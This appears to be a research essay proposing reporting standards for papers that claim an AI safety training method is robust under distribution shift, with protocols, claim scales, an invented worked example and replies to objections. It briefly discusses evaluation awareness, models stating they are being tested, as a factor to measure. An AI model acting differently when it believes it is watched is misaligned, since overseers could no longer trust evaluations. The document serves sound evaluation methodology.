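A paper that claims robustness should name its training set and show that its method outperforms a baseline given equal resources. The test data should differ from the training set and should have played no part in developing or choosing the method. Existing standards for AI evaluation cover parts of this, but most of them concern tests of a finished model. Comparing two ways of training a model requires several further steps.

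### Existing standards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty, whether anybody checked the automated grader, and which results would have changed the conclusion. STREAM rates only the report, so a full description of a poor test could still score well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the other two lacked, so all three companies could probably have disclosed more.

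*Best Practice* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide from nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a draft of voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide mainly covers automated tests of capability and excludes propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Misalignment rates are therefore outside its scope, but most of its advice on handling test data still applies to them.

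*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a template for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. The template includes the number of independent trials, the number of harmful answers and the claim those numbers support. The table compares these three items with what a claim about a training method needs.

| Does the standard call for this? | STREAM | International Network | Kaur |
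|---|---|---|---|
| A plan fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An untouched final test | No | Yes | Yes |
| A check of the automated judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| A report on evaluation awareness | No | Yes | No |
| The training data to which the test is new | No | No | No |
| A training baseline with equal resources | No | No | No |
| Repeated training runs | No | No | No |

The last three rows are missing because someone testing one finished model doesn't need them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, comes somewhat closer. It suggests reporting separate results for unfamiliar, hostile and long tasks, along with random seeds, the judge's prompts and the judge's agreement with people.

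*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct that would require at least one independent, hostile replication of every major safety claim. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the 95% interval for the share citing such a check reaches 28%, but independent checks are evidently not routine. Authors can't supply an independent replication alone, so it makes more sense as a reason for extra trust in a claim than as a condition for publishing it.

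### A protocol in eight steps

"New" in the table marks a proposal without a published source. There is no direct evidence yet that alignment papers following all eight steps hold up better, but each step addresses an error that has affected published comparisons.

| Step | Error it prevents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the shift and the training data it is relative to | Treating familiar data as unfamiliar | New |
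| 2. Fix the selection rule in advance | Choosing the rule that favours the new method | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz; International Network |
| 3. Separate the tests for development, selection and the final result | Mistaking luck or a close fit to one test for a general gain | International Network; Chen and colleagues |
| 4. Give the baseline equal data, compute and tuning | Crediting an idea with the effect of extra resources | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
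| 5. Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds | Crediting a method with one lucky run or search | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
| 6. Report every test and the worst one | Leaving out failures or hiding them in an average | Navaie; International Network |
| 7. Check refusals, capability, the judge and evaluation awareness | Mistaking some other change for better behaviour | Beyer and colleagues; Ren and colleagues; International Network |
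| 8. Match the claim to the evidence | Turning one result into general robustness | Kaur; the scale of claims below is new |

### Before training starts

A paper should describe the shift more specifically than "out-of-distribution", for example as "safety-trained on chats, tested as an agent with tools". If the pretraining data are private, the paper should claim only that the test is new relative to the safety training.

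It should also report the same measure on familiar prompts. Let $m$ be a misalignment rate, $B$ the baseline and $N$ the new method. The extra gain under shift is

$$\big(m_B^{\text{shifted}}-m_N^{\text{shifted}}\big)-\big(m_B^{\text{familiar}}-m_N^{\text{familiar}}\big)$$

A paper that claims robustness should report how much more its method reduces misbehavior under the shift than on familiar prompts. If the difference is near zero, the method makes the model safer but doesn't specifically protect it against the shift. That may be just as useful, but it's a different claim. The paper should also report relative reductions, because a baseline that rarely misbehaves on familiar prompts leaves little room for an absolute reduction there.

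The selection rule should say which score decides, which checkpoints are eligible and which side effects disqualify a model. The same rule has to apply to the baseline. Writing this down need not take long. Chen and colleagues had their AI agents write a short paper on each method before training, stating its objective, data and settings, and then froze the text. A second program rejected any method whose code differed materially from its paper.

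A paper can report where its experiments departed from the plan, so that readers can decide how much the changes matter. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, has a table comparing what the researchers registered with what they did. They had planned to use no system prompt but added a generic one. They had also planned a structured evaluation of every response in the main run, but only 245 of 3,600 received one.

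The International Network suggests using two to five test items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. It calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. These percentages are only a starting point, and they can leave too few items to compare safety methods. A benchmark with 500 prompts would leave 100 to 150 for the final result, but detecting a drop from 8% to 5% takes about a thousand for each model. It's better to work out the size of the final test before splitting the items.

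If the selection test and the final test are random splits of the same benchmark, they can't show whether a method works only on that benchmark. The final test should therefore come from another source, and preferably differ from the selection test in ways that users' situations might also differ from it.

### A fair comparison

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats tuning as part of a method and says that every algorithm should get "a comparable opportunity to perform well". For training methods, that means giving each one the same number of trials, counting failed ones, and the same effort on generating and filtering data. If a new method uses a large model to write its training examples, that computation counts too.

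The baseline also has to fit the claim. The textbook's example is a safety method that produces fewer safety violations than an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, as anyone would expect. A stronger comparison would include established safety methods and simple hand-written rules. Likewise, an alignment paper needs to compare its method with well-tuned ordinary safety training, not only with the model before safety training. A baseline tuned only for helpfulness doesn't provide a fair comparison on safety.

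Shared software can make such comparisons easier. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) is a toolkit for studying whether fine-tuning damages a model's safety. It provides a common catalogue of datasets, methods and metrics, and records the full configuration of every run. Researchers who propose a new method can rerun older ones instead of copying their scores, though they still have to tune the older methods enough.

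Repeating the whole procedure means repeating the hyperparameter search as well as the final training run, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did.

The best and worst of several test scores are both partly due to luck. Testing again with new prompts can show whether an apparent weakness is real.

The "worst" category can also mean either the one with the highest failure rate or the one that produces the most failures in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying a model's failure rate in a category by how common such requests are in real conversations. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku did worse on violence or extremism, refusing 80.6% of test requests, than on sexual content, where it refused 84.8%. But sexual requests were more than seven times as common, so the formula gives more unrefused requests for sexual content (0.90% of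 all queries) than for violence (0.15%). The published table instead lists 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence, which seems to be an arithmetic error. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so a rare category can still be more important.

### Checks on the safety score

The paper should report both models' capability scores and their refusals of harmless requests. If one model refuses more, a comparison on only the prompts that both answered is also useful.

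The International Network advises comparing an automated judge with human graders on a representative sample. When a paper compares two models, the sample should include answers from both. If training used one judge's scores, a different judge should grade the final test.

The International Network recommends reporting evaluation awareness as how often a model's outputs include a claim that it is being tested. A training paper should give this figure for both models it compares. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues went further and rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness.

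A paper should also show that its test can catch a bad model. Kaur recommends running the test on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. If that model passes, we learn very little when the new model passes. We learn equally little from a test that every model fails, safe or unsafe.

### A scale of permitted claims

Each claim in the table needs its own evidence and everything listed above it. "Better" always means better than a named alternative.

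| Claim | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| Better on this test | Scores for both models on the same prompts, with an interval for random variation in their answers |
| Better on similar prompts | Untouched prompts, with an interval that also covers the choice of prompts |
| A better training method for such prompts | An equally resourced baseline and repeated training of both |
| Better under one named shift | A test that is new relative to the named training data, and the checks on refusals, capability, judge and awareness |
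| Better across named kinds of shift | An untouched test for each kind, with all results reported and no clear loss on the worst |

The first two rows follow NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation (February 2026), which distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because a different set of questions might have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the larger population.

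Kaur also has a scale of claims that depends mostly on the number of prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, we can be 95% confident that its harmful rate on such prompts is below 0.57%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts. A researcher comparing two models needs even more, about 3,700 prompts for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful rate from 1% to 0.5%. This scale complements the one above, because even a huge test of familiar prompts doesn't measure performance under a shift, and a small test of unfamiliar ones may be too imprecise to support any conclusion.

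Neither scale is enough to show that a model is safe in deployment. A test that finds no harmful responses puts an upper bound on the harmful rate only for prompts like those in the test. The model could still fail constantly on a kind of request that is common in real use but almost absent from the test.

A company that wants to claim a safer product has to test the whole product, because the system around the model matters too. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical services that use the same model. One returns the model's first answer, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both services. In an experiment with three leading models, Vishwarupe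 and colleagues also found that instructions to help users verify answers had a large effect on one model and no measurable effect on another.

### An invented example

In an invented example, researchers report that a new kind of safety training cuts a model's misalignment rate from 20% to 8%. They train on ordinary chats and run two tests, both of which give the model tools. They use the first test to choose among trained models and do not use the second until the end.

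| Model | Selection test (%) | Final test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20 | 20 |
| Tuned baseline | 13 | 13 |
| New method | 8 | 10 |

The headline gain is 12 points. Well-tuned ordinary safety training accounts for 7 of those points. Another 2 disappear on the final test, perhaps because the selected models scored well by chance or suited the first test unusually well. The remaining lead is 3 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4 over five repeats of the whole procedure, so the new method could be anywhere from 1 point worse than the baseline to 7 points better.

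The researchers could report their study like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Training data and shift | Safety training on chats; tests with tools; pretraining data unknown |
| Selection rule | Lowest misalignment rate on the selection test among models that pass the capability check; fixed before training |
| Final test | 2,000 prompts from another source, used once |
| Baseline | Ordinary safety training with the same data budget and compute |
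| Tuning | 20 settings for each method |
| Repeats | Five complete searches for each method |
| Familiar prompts | Baseline 9%, new method 6% |
| Final result | Baseline 13%, new method 10%; difference 3 ± 4 points across repeats |
| Other final tests, and the worst | None, so no claim about other shifts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Baseline 3%, new method 4% |
| Capability | Average scores within 1 point |
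| Judge | Not used in training; checked against people on 100 answers from each method |
| Stated awareness of the test | Baseline 12%, new method 13% |

A paper may claim that its training, applied only to chats, lowered the misalignment rate in tasks with tools from 20% to 10%. The starting model is fixed, so only the new method contributes variation between runs. If the new and baseline methods vary equally between runs, the interval for this 10-point drop is about plus or minus 3 points. The choice of prompts adds some uncertainty, but not enough to cast doubt on a drop this large. However, the claim is about the whole training package, and the baseline package gives most of the same benefit.

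These results don't justify claiming that the new method is better than ordinary safety training, or that it is specifically robust to the shift. It leads by 3 points on both familiar and shifted prompts, so the extra gain under shift is zero. The results also don't justify calling the two methods equally good, because a 7-point advantage for the new method is still plausible. If the new method is much cheaper, a developer might still reasonably use it, since it is unlikely to be more than about a point worse.

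More repeats could settle the question. If the true lead is 3 points and the variation between runs stays the same, about 15 repeats of each method would give an 80% chance of a significant result. The paper can also report the 5-point lead on the selection test, as long as it says that the researchers used that test to choose the models.

### A reduced protocol for small budgets

The hypothetical study takes 200 training runs, because it tries 20 settings for each of two methods and repeats that search five times. Searching once and then retraining each method's best setting with five new seeds takes only 50 runs, but it doesn't measure how much the results depend on chance in the search. A paper that uses the smaller design should say that its interval covers only variation from retraining.

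The International Network says it remains an open question what evaluators with limited resources should do first. The following order is a new proposal:

1. Name the shift, write down the selection rule and report every test. These steps need almost no computation.
2. Keep one final test untouched. Running it usually costs far less than another round of training.
3. Split the tuning budget evenly between the baseline and the new method, even if each gets only five trials.
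4. Retrain both with at least three seeds, on a smaller model if necessary.
5. Run a short test of refusals on harmless requests, and read about 100 answers from each method to check the judge.

A well-tuned baseline should take priority over extra seeds, because repeating runs against a poorly tuned one only measures the wrong difference more precisely. If the budget covers only one run of each method, a paper can still compare the two resulting models, but it can't show which method would usually produce a more robust one.

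Researchers who can't run every experiment should first drop extra variants of the new method and extra benchmarks of the same kind. A paper that compares one variant with a good baseline and includes a real final test is more informative than one that compares six variants with a score copied from an earlier paper.

### Objections to stricter standards

The compute needed for thorough evaluation is a serious objection to requiring it, especially for universities. Beyer and colleagues note that one common attack on language models takes 256,000 forward passes (single evaluations of the model) for every test prompt. But small, incompatible tests also use up compute, because later researchers have to retrain models and rerun the baselines before they can compare results. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose that each new dataset include a fixed small portion for quick experiments, and that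 papers use the full set for their headline claims. They acknowledge the risk that people will treat the small portion as sufficient.

AI agents may reduce the labour cost of a fair comparison. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour to human researchers. One agent could spend as long improving the baseline as another spends on the new method. Training runs would still cost money, though, and nobody will retrain a leading model 15 times to narrow a confidence interval. For such models, researchers can realistically repeat the experiments on smaller versions and make a more modest claim about the large one.

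A second worry is that strict standards would kill good ideas before anyone had developed them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accepted that a method without a proper selection rule could be a useful stepping stone. The protocol restricts what a paper can claim, not whether it can be published. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a series of four studies of groups of AI agents, shows one way to publish early work while limiting its claims. The researchers labelled the first study exploratory and did not register it. They registered the second between its exploratory and confirmatory stages, and also registered the other two.

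Labels may not be enough if reviewers reject every paper that makes only a modest claim. There is also a real chance that a fair but small tuning budget will miss the unusual settings a method needs. An inconclusive comparison should therefore not count as a refutation, and the paper should show the interval.

If a test is kept secret, outsiders can't check whether its questions are sensible or its grades correct. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show dangerous details to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. Independent bodies can also run the tests themselves. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a US programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme initially focuses on image analysis, so it doesn't yet help with claims about safety behaviour.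 In both arrangements, the public has to trust the independent body.

Public tests are open to inspection, but they can end up in training data. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out sets regularly, for instance every quarter, because a model that finished training before a release can't have memorized it. Organizers could also keep each test secret while it is in use and publish it afterwards. If they post a cryptographic fingerprint of the test at the start, outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed it. Developers could still train on older tests in the same style. A new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so the baseline has to be evaluated on each one too.

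The hardest objection is that nobody can test every future shift. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests could do so for a general-purpose system, but compares testing to medical trials, which make claims about treatments more reliable even though they can't cover every kind of patient. The comparison has limits because, unlike diseases, attackers look for gaps in a model's training.

Even under generous assumptions, a few successes say little about shifts in general. Suppose researchers could draw kinds of shift at random from all those a model will ever meet, and the new method did better than the baseline on every one they drew. If it actually does so on a fraction $1-q$ of all kinds, the chance of $k$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

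$$q=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

| Kinds of shift tested, all successful | Share of all kinds on which the method might still fail to help |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't improve these figures. Researchers can't sample future shifts at random, and they tend to test the ones they have thought of. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of 210 safety benchmarks covered only known risks with predefined triggers, and 72 included a statement of their own blind spots. A paper that tests three kinds of shift should therefore name those three and claim nothing about the rest.
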